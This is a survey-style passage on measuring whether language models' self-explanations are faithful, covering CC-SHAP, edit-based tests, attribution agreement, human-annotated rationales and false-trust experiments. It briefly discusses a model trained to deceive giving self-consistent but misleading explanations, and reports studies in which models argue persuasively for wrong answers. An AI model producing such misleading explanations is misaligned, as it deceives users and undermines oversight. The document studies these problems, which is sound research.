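The comparisons described so far need a rationale that names particular words. A free-text explanation, such as "The acting makes up for the slow plot", doesn't identify which input words to delete. A sufficiency test doesn't suit it either, because the explanation can add to the input without being able to replace it. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". On the five-choice version of the dataset containing this question, a model that saw only human-written explanations and the answer choices was right 69% of the time, compared with 81% for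 a model that also saw the questions.

Researchers have therefore tried a less direct comparison. They run an attribution method once on the answer and once on the explanation, then check whether the same input words influenced both.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5, a small transformer, to write a label followed by an explanation. They worried that a model trained on both tasks might learn to do each one well separately, leaving its explanations unconnected to its labels.

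The first test added random noise to the input embeddings. If connected processes produce the label and the explanation, both should get worse at about the same noise level, and they did. On one dataset, label accuracy fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. In the hamburger example, the model still answered "have fun" with a sensible reason at 15, but at 20 its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". This is weak evidence of a connection, because two unrelated models given the same noisy input might also get worse at the same level.

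The second test used gradients to find the input words that mattered most to the label and, separately, those that mattered most to the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words for one output, retrained the model on the masked data, and measured the effect on the other output. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered most to the label. Masking the label's top words also harmed the explanations more than random masking did.

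Comparison with random words is a weak test, since a word like "hamburger" probably matters more than "the" to almost any output. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### How CC-SHAP works

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a score for individual explanations. Their measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values and has four steps:

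1. Estimate the Shapley value φ_j of each input token j for the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|, so that outputs with different probabilities become comparable. The ratios keep their signs.
3. Do the same for every token t of the explanation, and average the ratios over its T tokens: c_j = (1/T) Σ_t r_j^t.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the answer's list and the explanation's list. The result lies between −1 and 1.

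In the toy review, the Shapley values for the answer "positive" were 30 for "superb", 10 for "but" and −10 for "drags". Dividing each by the sum of their absolute values, 50, gives ratios of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. Suppose the model's explanation has two content words, "superb" and "acting", and each depends only on the same word in the review. Averaging over the two explanation words gives ratios of 0.5 for "superb" and 0.5 for "acting". Only "superb" has a nonzero ratio in both lists, so the products add up to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Dividing this by the product of the lists' lengths, about 0.663 and 0.707, gives a CC-SHAP of about 0.64.

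Real explanations also contain words like "is", which depend mostly on the preceding words of the explanation and only a little on the input. Step 2 scales up the input's tiny contributions to these words until they count as much as its contributions to "superb". Parcalabescu and Frank added a check to catch extreme cases, which they say are very rare.

The Shapley values are also rough estimates. An input of 40 tokens has about a trillion subsets, and CC-SHAP samples 81 of them. Even so, one example takes about four minutes.

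Like removal tests, CC-SHAP depends on how the model handles incomplete text, because SHAP computes its values by masking parts of the input. CC-SHAP avoids specially written edits, but the description of it in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of how compressing a model affects its self-explanations, as needing no edits or perturbations of the input is not quite accurate.

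CC-SHAP also doesn't require anyone to interpret the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank count this as an advantage, since programs can't yet reliably judge whether an explanation mentions a given reason. But the score ignores what the explanation claims. The explanations "The acting is superb" and "The acting is not superb" could depend on the same words of the review and get nearly the same score.

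### Six tests on the same model

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. Most of the earlier tests edit the input or the explanation and check whether the model's answer changes. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed each test on e-SNLI.

| Test | Edit | An explanation fails if | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
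|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Insert a word into the input | The answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word | 65 | 52 | 58 |
| Biasing features | Add a hint, such as a suggested answer | The answer changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint | 1 | 38 | 100 |
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The answer stays the same | 53 | 27 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same | 57 | 27 | 0 |
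| Adding mistakes | Put an error into the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 58 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the start of the reasoning | The answer changes | 47 | 71 | 100 |

Another test builds a new input out of the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the answer stays the same. It needs handwritten rules for each dataset, so Parcalabescu and Frank ran it on only one of the five tasks.

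For Llama 2 7B, the share of explanations judged faithful ranges from 1% to 65% across tests. Part of this gap arises because the 65% comes from a test of explanations written after the answer, while the other tests use chain of thought written before it. But results from the chain-of-thought tests alone still range from 1% to 58%. Llama 2 7B was also a poor model to test on this task, because when it answered before explaining, it was right 23% of the time, worse than guessing among three labels.

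Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Early answering and paraphrasing both largely measure how easily a model's answer changes when its reasoning does, but early answering counts an unchanged answer as a failure and paraphrasing counts it as a success. GPT-2's answers almost never changed, whatever happened to its reasoning, so it scored 0% on early answering and 100% on paraphrasing. Llama 2 7B's scores on the two tests add up to 100, and those of its chat version add up to 98.

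CC-SHAP scores on e-SNLI were close to zero. For explanations written after the answer, they ranged from −0.11 for Llama 2 7B to 0.18 for the chat version of Mistral 7B. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the answers and explanations depended on almost unrelated parts of the input. But imprecise Shapley estimates would also push the scores toward zero, because random errors in two lists of values make the lists look less alike.

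Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually had higher CC-SHAP scores than the versions without chat training, but the average of the other tests didn't consistently favor the Llama chat models. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size. Of the earlier tests, counterfactual edits correlated with CC-SHAP most often.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness, because the tests only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of the network that produce the answer may not overlap with those that produce the explanation, and a model trained to deceive could give consistent outputs without revealing the real reasons for its answers.

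On this view, an inconsistency counts against an explanation, but a pass is only provisional because a different edit might have exposed a contradiction. It also holds that the tests are like a police officer questioning a suspect for hours in the hope of finding a contradiction, and that a better test would be closer to a lie detector, which uses internal signs that are harder to suppress.

They also cite the tests' widely differing results as evidence for their position. The differences show that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but one of them could still measure faithfulness better than the rest. The claim that self-consistency isn't sufficient is better supported, because the tests don't rule out an explanation that depends on the right words but is wrong about them.

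CC-SHAP is also more like the other tests than its designers suggest. They argue that it comes closer to a model's inner workings because it shows how much each input token contributes. But Shapley values describe how the output changes when tokens are missing, so two models that work differently inside could have identical values.

### Is self-consistency even necessary?

A model could accurately describe how it reached an answer even if it relied on different input words, or weighted them differently, when writing the description. The toy review shows how much the model's use of the input can differ between the answer and the description.

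Suppose a second explanation names "superb", "drags" and "but", and correctly describes what each one did. If each word again depends only on its counterpart in the review, each gets a ratio of one third. The products are 0.2 for "superb", 0.067 for "but" and −0.067 for "drags", which sum to 0.2, and CC-SHAP is 0.52. The earlier explanation scored 0.64, although it wrongly credited "acting" and left out two of the words that mattered. The accurate explanation scores lower for including "drags" because that word lowers the score for "positive" but makes the model more likely to write "drags" in its explanation, and cosine similarity treats opposite signs as disagreement.

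The tests that use edits can also fail faithful explanations. An inserted word may change the answer by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that names that part instead of the inserted word would be accurate but fail the test. Cutting a chain of thought short won't change the answer if the model can solve the problem without writing out its steps, even if the written steps match what it does internally. Parcalabescu and Frank raise a similar problem with hints, since a model can't be expected to mention a hint it didn't recognize.

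In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested whether such measures favor faithful explanations. They edited two copies of a model so that both would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. For that copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer."

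The table shows how often CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher when the explanation came after the answer. Choosing at random would give 0.5.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| Questions needing several steps | 0.475 | 0.560 |

Most of the results are close to chance. The two exceptions come from analogies, the task on which the edits worked least well. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations. On analogies, the supposedly faithful explanation had the higher probability less than half the time, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. On fact-checking, where the edits nearly always worked, CC-SHAP was only slightly better than chance.

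Counterfactual edits scored zero on every task, but these scores can't be compared with chance because the test gives only a pass or a fail, both explanations usually get the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they scored the chain-of-thought tests by changes in probability instead, the results rose sharply. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test went from 0.008 to 0.824. But the probability version scored only 0.280 with Gemma, so finer scoring doesn't make the test reliable. Paraphrasing did best overall, beating chance by a statistically significant margin in five of eight cases.

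The study is limited because its main experiments made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt, and used explanations written to match the edits rather than generated by the models. The results also don't strictly refute the claim of necessity, since a faithful explanation could score lower than an unfaithful one and still pass some minimum. But Parcalabescu and Frank say only that the contributions must be similar and don't set a minimum score, so the claim is hard to test. A low CC-SHAP score is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but doesn't prove it unfaithful.

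### Five explanations for every answer

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* analyzed 428,000 explanations by using faster attribution methods than CC-SHAP, which would have taken more than three years on one machine at four minutes per example. Two Llama models gave over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each. The researchers attributed each answer and explanation to the input with both LIME and layer integrated gradients (LIG), a version of integrated gradients that works at a chosen layer of the network. They scored each output by the log-probability of its full text, so they didn't have to average over tokens as CC-SHAP does.

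Cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation measure how similar the lists are. The table shows average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. "Worst" and "best" refer to the lowest- and highest-scoring of the five explanations for each answer.

| Attribution method | Comparison | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Cosine | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| LIME | Spearman | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.318 |
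| LIG | Cosine | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| LIG | Spearman | 0.338 | 0.417 | 0.491 |

The attributions for answers and explanations agree more under LIME when measured by cosine similarity, but much more under LIG when measured by Spearman correlation. This model's self-consistency therefore can't be stated without naming both the attribution method and the similarity measure. Whether an answer was correct made little difference. With LIME, average Spearman scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011.

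The researchers prefer Spearman correlation because it separates the five explanations more clearly. But random error in the attributions would also spread out the scores. If five random rankings of 75 tokens were each compared with the same fixed ranking, the best and worst correlations would differ by about 0.27 on average, the same gap as under LIME. Running LIME twice on the same explanation would show how much of the gap is noise.

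Cosine similarity has the opposite problem, since it barely distinguishes the five explanations. This may help explain why the CC-SHAP results hardly changed when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on one task, even though the models wrote different explanations each time. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the measure responds little to what an explanation says. Averages over 100 examples would also be fairly stable even if individual scores varied.

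LIME and LIG also disagree about which explanation is best. Across 10,880 ECQA questions, they ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top-three figure was about 0.6. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would also have the same first choice 20% of the time. The paper doesn't define the top-three figure. It could be the share of explanations that the two top-three lists have in common, or how often one method's first choice appears in the other's top three, but random rankings would give 0.6 in either case. The two methods therefore agree about as often as they would by chance.

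*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* concludes that self-consistency has several dimensions, and that each attribution method captures a different one. That may be true, since attribution methods often disagree about which words matter. But we would also expect chance-level agreement if the differences among five explanations of the same answer were mostly noise.

### Training explanations to match attributions

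The same researchers used the scores to train the models. For each question, they took the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman scores and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text. On ECQA, the mean LIME score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the score for the worst of five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary training on only the highest-scoring explanations lowered the mean to 0.107.

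These gains are smaller than some of the percentages make them look. On one set of science questions, the worst score rose from −0.019 to 0.018, which the researchers report as nearly doubling, a gain of 92.6%. They also say the pattern held for a Qwen model, but its worst score rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and its median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Even on ECQA, the trained Llama model's average explanation scored well below the untrained model's best of five, which averaged 0.313.

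Training toward one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. When models trained on LIG scores were evaluated with LIME, their mean Spearman scores changed by less than 0.005 in every case, sometimes downward. The researchers argue that the models hadn't merely learned to exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though it wasn't a training target. That argument is weak because the Spearman and cosine scores are computed from the same attribution lists, so exploiting a quirk of LIME could raise both. The better check is evaluation with a different attribution method, where the gains mostly disappeared.

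*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* had more success with a simpler target, training Tulu-2 models to name the word whose masking most lowered the probability of the predicted label. The smaller model's flip rate on sentiment rose from 12.0% to 30.0%, close to the 34.2% for the training words themselves. The larger model's flip rate rose on all three tasks. Training on correct labels produced no comparable gain, so extra practice at the task doesn't explain the improvement.

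Some of this learning carried over to other tasks. After the larger model trained on naming single words for sentiment, its flip rate also rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. It also got better at redacting texts and at editing them to reverse the answer, although it had trained only on naming words. But the smaller model got worse on news topics, where its flip rate fell from 24.8% to 19.9%, and models trained to redact or edit texts didn't reliably improve on new tasks.

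The training target and the test both depend on masking words, so success on one should help with the other. Still, the test checks whether the answer changes without the word the explanation named, while agreement between two attribution lists doesn't check any claim the explanation makes. It is unclear whether the models gained insight into their own computation or only became better at recognizing which words usually matter for a task. On news topics, the trained model often named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", which a human reader might also choose. Training a model on words that had influenced a different model would help to separate these two possibilities.

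## Human-annotated rationales as the reference

Attention weights, attribution scores and removal tests all describe the model, whereas human rationales come from people who have read the text but have never examined the model. According to a survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, researchers use human rationales to improve labeled data, train models and evaluate the rationales that models produce.

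### What annotators mark

In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), annotators saw two sentences and the correct label, then highlighted the words they considered essential to that label. If the second sentence followed from the first, they had to highlight at least one word in the first. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the second. If a model answers "neutral" because of a word in the first sentence and accurately reports this, its explanation can't match the reference.

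Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to focus on less obvious evidence rather than on words the two sentences share. In the earlier race dog example, a model may need "dog" in both sentences to work out that they describe the same animal, but an annotator following the instructions would probably skip it.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a fact-checking dataset whose annotators chose the labels themselves. They read a claim and the opening sections of related Wikipedia pages, decided whether the pages supported or refuted the claim, and recorded the sentences that justified their decision. The guideline was to imagine having "only the selected sentences" and ask whether these gave a strong reason to believe or reject the claim, so annotators needed to record enough evidence, but not all of it.

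For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues had experts search Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could be used as evidence. Compared with the experts' lists, the ordinary annotators' choices had a precision of 95% and a recall of 72%. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film listings. A model that cited one of these would have good evidence but might get no credit. The organizers of a later competition, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), therefore checked the new evidence that competing systems had found and used it to extend the test set.

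Annotators mark much more text when asked for all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark movie reviews and medical trial reports exhaustively. In the validation data, the exhaustive annotations covered 19% of the text in reviews, compared with 7% under the original instructions, and 4.5% of the text in trial reports, compared with 1.4%. A short model rationale could therefore have high recall against the original annotations but low recall against the exhaustive ones.

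In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) ran controlled experiments on two widely used datasets. They found that annotation quality depended heavily on workers' qualifications, and that instructions could steer good workers toward particular annotations. Some explanation methods scored better against rationales collected under particular instructions, so a ranking of methods may partly reflect how the researchers worded the task.

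Free-text references can contain errors. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations, 119 of the 1,221 development questions have the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys", which seemed valid for only one of them.

### Agreement between annotators

The table shows how much text annotators marked in the seven ERASER datasets and how well they agreed, according to DeYoung and colleagues.

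| Dataset | Average tokens | Share marked (training data) | Cohen's kappa | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured | none |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 | 199 |
| Movie reviews | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 | 96 |
| FEVER | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 | 24 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 | 99 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 | 100 |
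| e-SNLI | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 | 9,807 |

DeYoung and colleagues call this substantial agreement or better. But the highest figure comes from only 24 documents, and the method inflates some of the others. For e-SNLI, they compared each of three annotators with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote. On a long text, three people who each marked a quarter of the words at random would have an average kappa of about 0.43 with their own majority. The e-SNLI annotators clearly did better than that, but their agreement should be judged against a chance level above zero.

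Agreement is lower on subjective tasks. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on the marked words in two hate-speech datasets using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.49 for English posts and 0.62 for Portuguese comments.

Researchers usually merge annotations by majority vote, keeping the words that at least half of the annotators marked. They can also take the union, which keeps every word that anyone marked, or give each word a *soft* score equal to the share of annotators who marked it. In the toy review, suppose two annotators each marked {acting, superb} and a third marked {superb, drags, but}. The majority rationale is then {acting, superb}, and the union adds "drags" and "but". The soft scores are 1 for "superb", 0.67 for "acting", and 0.33 for both "drags" and "but".

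| Model's rationale | F1 against the majority | F1 against the union |
|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| superb, drags, but | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The merging rule reverses the ranking. Majority voting also discards the reading of the one annotator whose words match the toy model's formula.

### What a match tests

A match with human rationales measures plausibility, which matters if the explanations are for human readers. In free-text explanations, even plausibility is hard to measure by comparing wording. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with reference texts. Their model's explanations scored 22.4, and a third human explanation scored 22.5 against the other two. But when they read a sample of the model's explanations for correctly labeled pairs, they judged 35% correct.

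The method that agrees best with people can also differ from the one that does best on removal tests. DeYoung and colleagues measured how well attention and LIME ranked human-marked words above the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attention did better on five of the seven datasets, including movie reviews, where it scored 0.42 and LIME 0.28. But LIME did better on all seven in comprehensiveness, which is a removal test. Some of these figures are barely above chance. On CoS-E, attention scored 0.606 for agreement with people, and random scores got 0.594.

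### The argument against human judgment

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgments of an explanation's quality nor human-provided labels should play any part in evaluating faithfulness.

Their first reason is that people can't see how a model reached its answer, so researchers can't build a dataset of faithful rationales by asking annotators to supply them. An annotator who marks "superb" in a review tells us about the review, not the model. This is hard to dispute, but annotators might still mark the same words that the model used.

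Their point that wrong answers also need explaining counts against human rationales too, because these normally justify the correct label and are a poor reference for any other answer. If the toy model had answered "negative" because of "drags" and reported this accurately, its explanation would share no words with the human rationale {acting, superb}.

Finally, gold labels reflect what people think the model should do, so evaluations that depend on them reward a model for citing the reasons people think it should have had. How much this distorts the result depends on how far the model's method differs from a person's, which an evaluation of faithfulness can't assume.

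### The case for a limited role

The best argument for using human rationales anyway is that some tasks are hard to solve without the evidence people mark. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. If a model reliably classifies such claims correctly and has no other source for the answer, it must be using sentences like this one, which people also mark. The argument fails if the model has already learned where Kauai is, if several passages give the same information, or if the label can be predicted from something else in the data.

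Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, provide some support for the idea that people mark the evidence a task requires. They tested RoBERTa on only the human-marked words, first with ordinary training and then with training on texts shortened in the same way. On four of six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model given the full text.

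This shows that the marked words can be enough for the task, but not that a model given the full text relies on them. The marking rules may also have helped the model predict the label. In e-SNLI, an empty selection from the first sentence indicates that the pair is neutral, and a model trained on the selections could learn this.

Models can also succeed without the evidence people use. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair chose the right label 67% of the time. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions, so the model didn't need to compare the sentences.

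Human explanations can help expose such shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues trained separate models to predict the label and to write the explanation, giving them only the second sentence. Out of 100 examples, the predicted label was right for 66, but the explanation was right for only about 7. However, a language model that sees both sentences can use a shortcut to choose its label and still write the explanation a person would give.

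The table shows what agreement with people can reveal, assuming that annotators marked all the relevant evidence.

| The model relied on | Its explanation names | Matches people | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evidence | Human evidence | yes | yes |
| A shortcut | The shortcut | no | yes |
| Human evidence | Something else | no | no |
| A shortcut | Human evidence | yes | no |

A mismatch between a model's explanation and the human rationale is a reason to investigate, but it could mean that the model used bad evidence and reported it accurately, that it used good evidence and misreported it, or that the annotations are incomplete. A match is no safer to interpret, because a model that relies on a shortcut but gives a conventional explanation can still score perfectly.

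### How human rationales do on removal tests

If human rationales were a gold standard for faithfulness, they should score well when researchers remove the marked words or keep only those words. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including FEVER, e-SNLI, and Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They defined sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in the answer's probability, so higher is better, and counted any rise as no change.

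Human rationales often did poorly, and their scores depended on the model. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and was much lower for the simplest models. Sufficiency showed nearly the opposite pattern. RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall, but on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had leveled off.

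Some of this variation reflects what a model answers when it sees no text at all. For comments without a personal attack, annotators had little or nothing to mark. RoBERTa's default answer was "no attack", so an empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient and not at all comprehensive. Carton and colleagues correct for this with

normalized sufficiency = (S_rationale − S_empty) / (1 − S_empty),

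where S is their version of sufficiency. In the toy review, keeping only "superb" and "drags" lowers the score from 80 to 60, so S is 0.80. An empty review scores 50, which gives an S of 0.70. Normalized sufficiency is therefore only 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. They normalize comprehensiveness by dividing it by the fall in probability when all the text is removed.

After this correction, rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than empty ones. On FEVER, removing the human evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the correction eliminated most of that difference. Similar gaps between labels remained for movie reviews and reading comprehension, so default answers don't explain all the variation.

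Individual examples show several reasons for low scores. For a claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out*, annotators left out the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency was 0.005. In an abusive Wikipedia comment, they marked one insult but missed another, so removing the marked one hardly affected the prediction. In an e-SNLI pair, they marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which is the whole contradiction, but sufficiency was still only 0.002 because the model hadn't learned to recognize the contradiction from those two words.

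Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. Their results show that training a model to imitate human rationales won't necessarily improve its removal scores. The results don't establish that removal tests are the better standard, since a sensible rationale fails in the "sits" example because of the model. Their models are old, though later researchers have also masked human rationales in large language models.

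### Several valid references

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize the use of a single human rationale even as a measure of plausibility. People with different backgrounds and values may explain the same decision differently, especially on subjective tasks, and scoring against a single reference counts all but one of their explanations as wrong. Expertise also matters, since a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, but don't test, accepting several valid explanations and having domain experts check that the measures suit the task.

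A majority vote can discard a minority annotator's reasons, as an example from Muscato and colleagues shows. Two annotators labeled a post about immigration as hate speech. A third labeled it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot", so the majority rationale leaves that word out. If a model called the post offensive because of "idiot" and explained this accurately, its explanation would be compared with the other annotators' reasons for a different label.

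Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models to focus their attention on the words people had marked, using different ways of merging the annotations. They conclude that softer references generally give better results, but the evidence is mixed. The table shows F1 on individual words for one training method. The two soft versions differ in how training penalized deviations from the annotators.

| Human rationales used in training | English posts | Portuguese comments |
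|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.745 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.556 |
| Soft, version 1 | 0.474 | 0.322 |
| Soft, version 2 | 0.681 | 0.655 |

One soft version did best on the English data, but majority voting did best on the Portuguese data. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable. They also acknowledge that some disagreement reflects error rather than different perspectives.

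Accepting several references makes it easier to match one by chance. A random pair of words from the toy review has an average F1 of 0.25 against {acting, superb}. If the pair is also scored against {drags, but} and only the better score counts, the average rises to 0.43. Studies with several references therefore need a random baseline scored in the same way.

Paying experts leaves less money for collecting multiple annotations of each document. DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals an average of $13 per document to annotate trial reports, which took about half an hour each. Only one person annotated each report, so the researchers could not check their expectation that experts would agree.

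### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Some studies ask people how convincing an explanation is instead of comparing it with the words annotators marked. This measures plausibility directly, but people can also find explanations of wrong answers convincing.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked models to argue for a wrong but reasonable answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. Raters scored how convincing the answer was before and after reading the argument, choosing 1, 3 or 5. GPT-4's arguments raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, Claude's from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. The last two increases are tiny compared with the differences between the starting averages, which can't be due to the arguments because raters hadn't read them yet.

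In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with GPT-4o. On a five-point scale of how likely an answer was, arguments in favor raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 on one set of commonsense questions and 0.45 on another, but lowered the average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is less certain than they thought. After reading the arguments, people still rated correct answers about a point higher than wrong ones on average.

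In both experiments, the researchers chose the answers and asked the models to argue for them. The results show that models can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often their ordinary self-explanations do so.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each participant judged eight answers. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers they accepted. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of right answers accepted.

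| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Showing people an argument for an answer made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 53% to 58%, but each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the rise amounts to about five judgments. Acceptance of wrong answers fell noticeably only when people saw arguments on both sides.

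Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their data, it was lower with a one-sided explanation (43.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%), although they report that one-sided explanations increased it. The rate fell because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. It was lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments both for and against.

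None of these experiments measured faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer could help readers reject that answer by showing the bad inference behind it. But if developers select explanations by how convincing people find them, they may favor ones that make errors harder to notice.

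## Studies that apply several references to the same rationales

A method can agree well with human rationales and do poorly on removal tests, as attention did compared with LIME on several ERASER datasets. Results from separate studies are hard to combine, though, because their models, tasks and prompts differ. A few studies avoid this problem by scoring the same rationales against several references.

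### Prompted words, attention and gradients

Fayyaz and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested five models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo) on e-SNLI, FEVER and a set of medical biographies, in which the model has to classify a person as a psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist or physician.

To get *prompted* rationales, the researchers gave a model the text and a label and asked it to list the most important words. For the three open models, they also took the words that scored highest on attention, saliency and input×gradient. They compared each list with the annotators' words using F1. They then masked the listed words and recorded the flip rate, and did the same with the annotators' words and, as a baseline, random words.

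The paper has two versions with different conclusions. The table comes from the revised version of October 2024 and shows results for Mistral-7B on e-SNLI after *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on the task's correct labels.

| Source of the words | Match with people (F1) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 35.3 | 16.3% |
| Attention | 42.1 | 43.7% |
| Saliency | 49.7 | 50.0% |
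| Annotators | | 50.0% |
| Random | 26.5 | 27.0% |

Saliency ranked first, attention second and prompting last on both references. The flip rates of saliency and attention differ by only 19 of the 300 test pairs, which could be chance. The poor result for prompting is harder to dismiss as chance. The prompted words matched the human rationales better than random words did, but masking them changed fewer answers than masking random words did.

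Removing the words that annotators chose flipped as many of Mistral's labels as removing the words that saliency chose, although the annotators knew nothing about the model. After training on the task, Mistral evidently depended on much of the evidence that people use. Human rationales were therefore informative about this model, but the removal test was needed to establish this.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain the low flip rate for prompted words. The original version of the e-SNLI prompt asked for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship" between the two sentences. A model could answer this question about the text well without naming the words that determined its own label.

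### Models that give every input the same label

Before fine-tuning, the removal test didn't work for some models. In the revised version, masking the whole e-SNLI input changed under 2% of answers for two of them, so masking part of it couldn't show which part mattered. The original version explains that the models were giving nearly every pair the same label. The open models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

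The table gives flip rates from the original version, before fine-tuning.

| Model | e-SNLI, all words masked | e-SNLI, annotators' words masked | Biographies, all words masked | Biographies, annotators' words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 4.0% | 97.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 2.0% | 60.0% | 38.2% |
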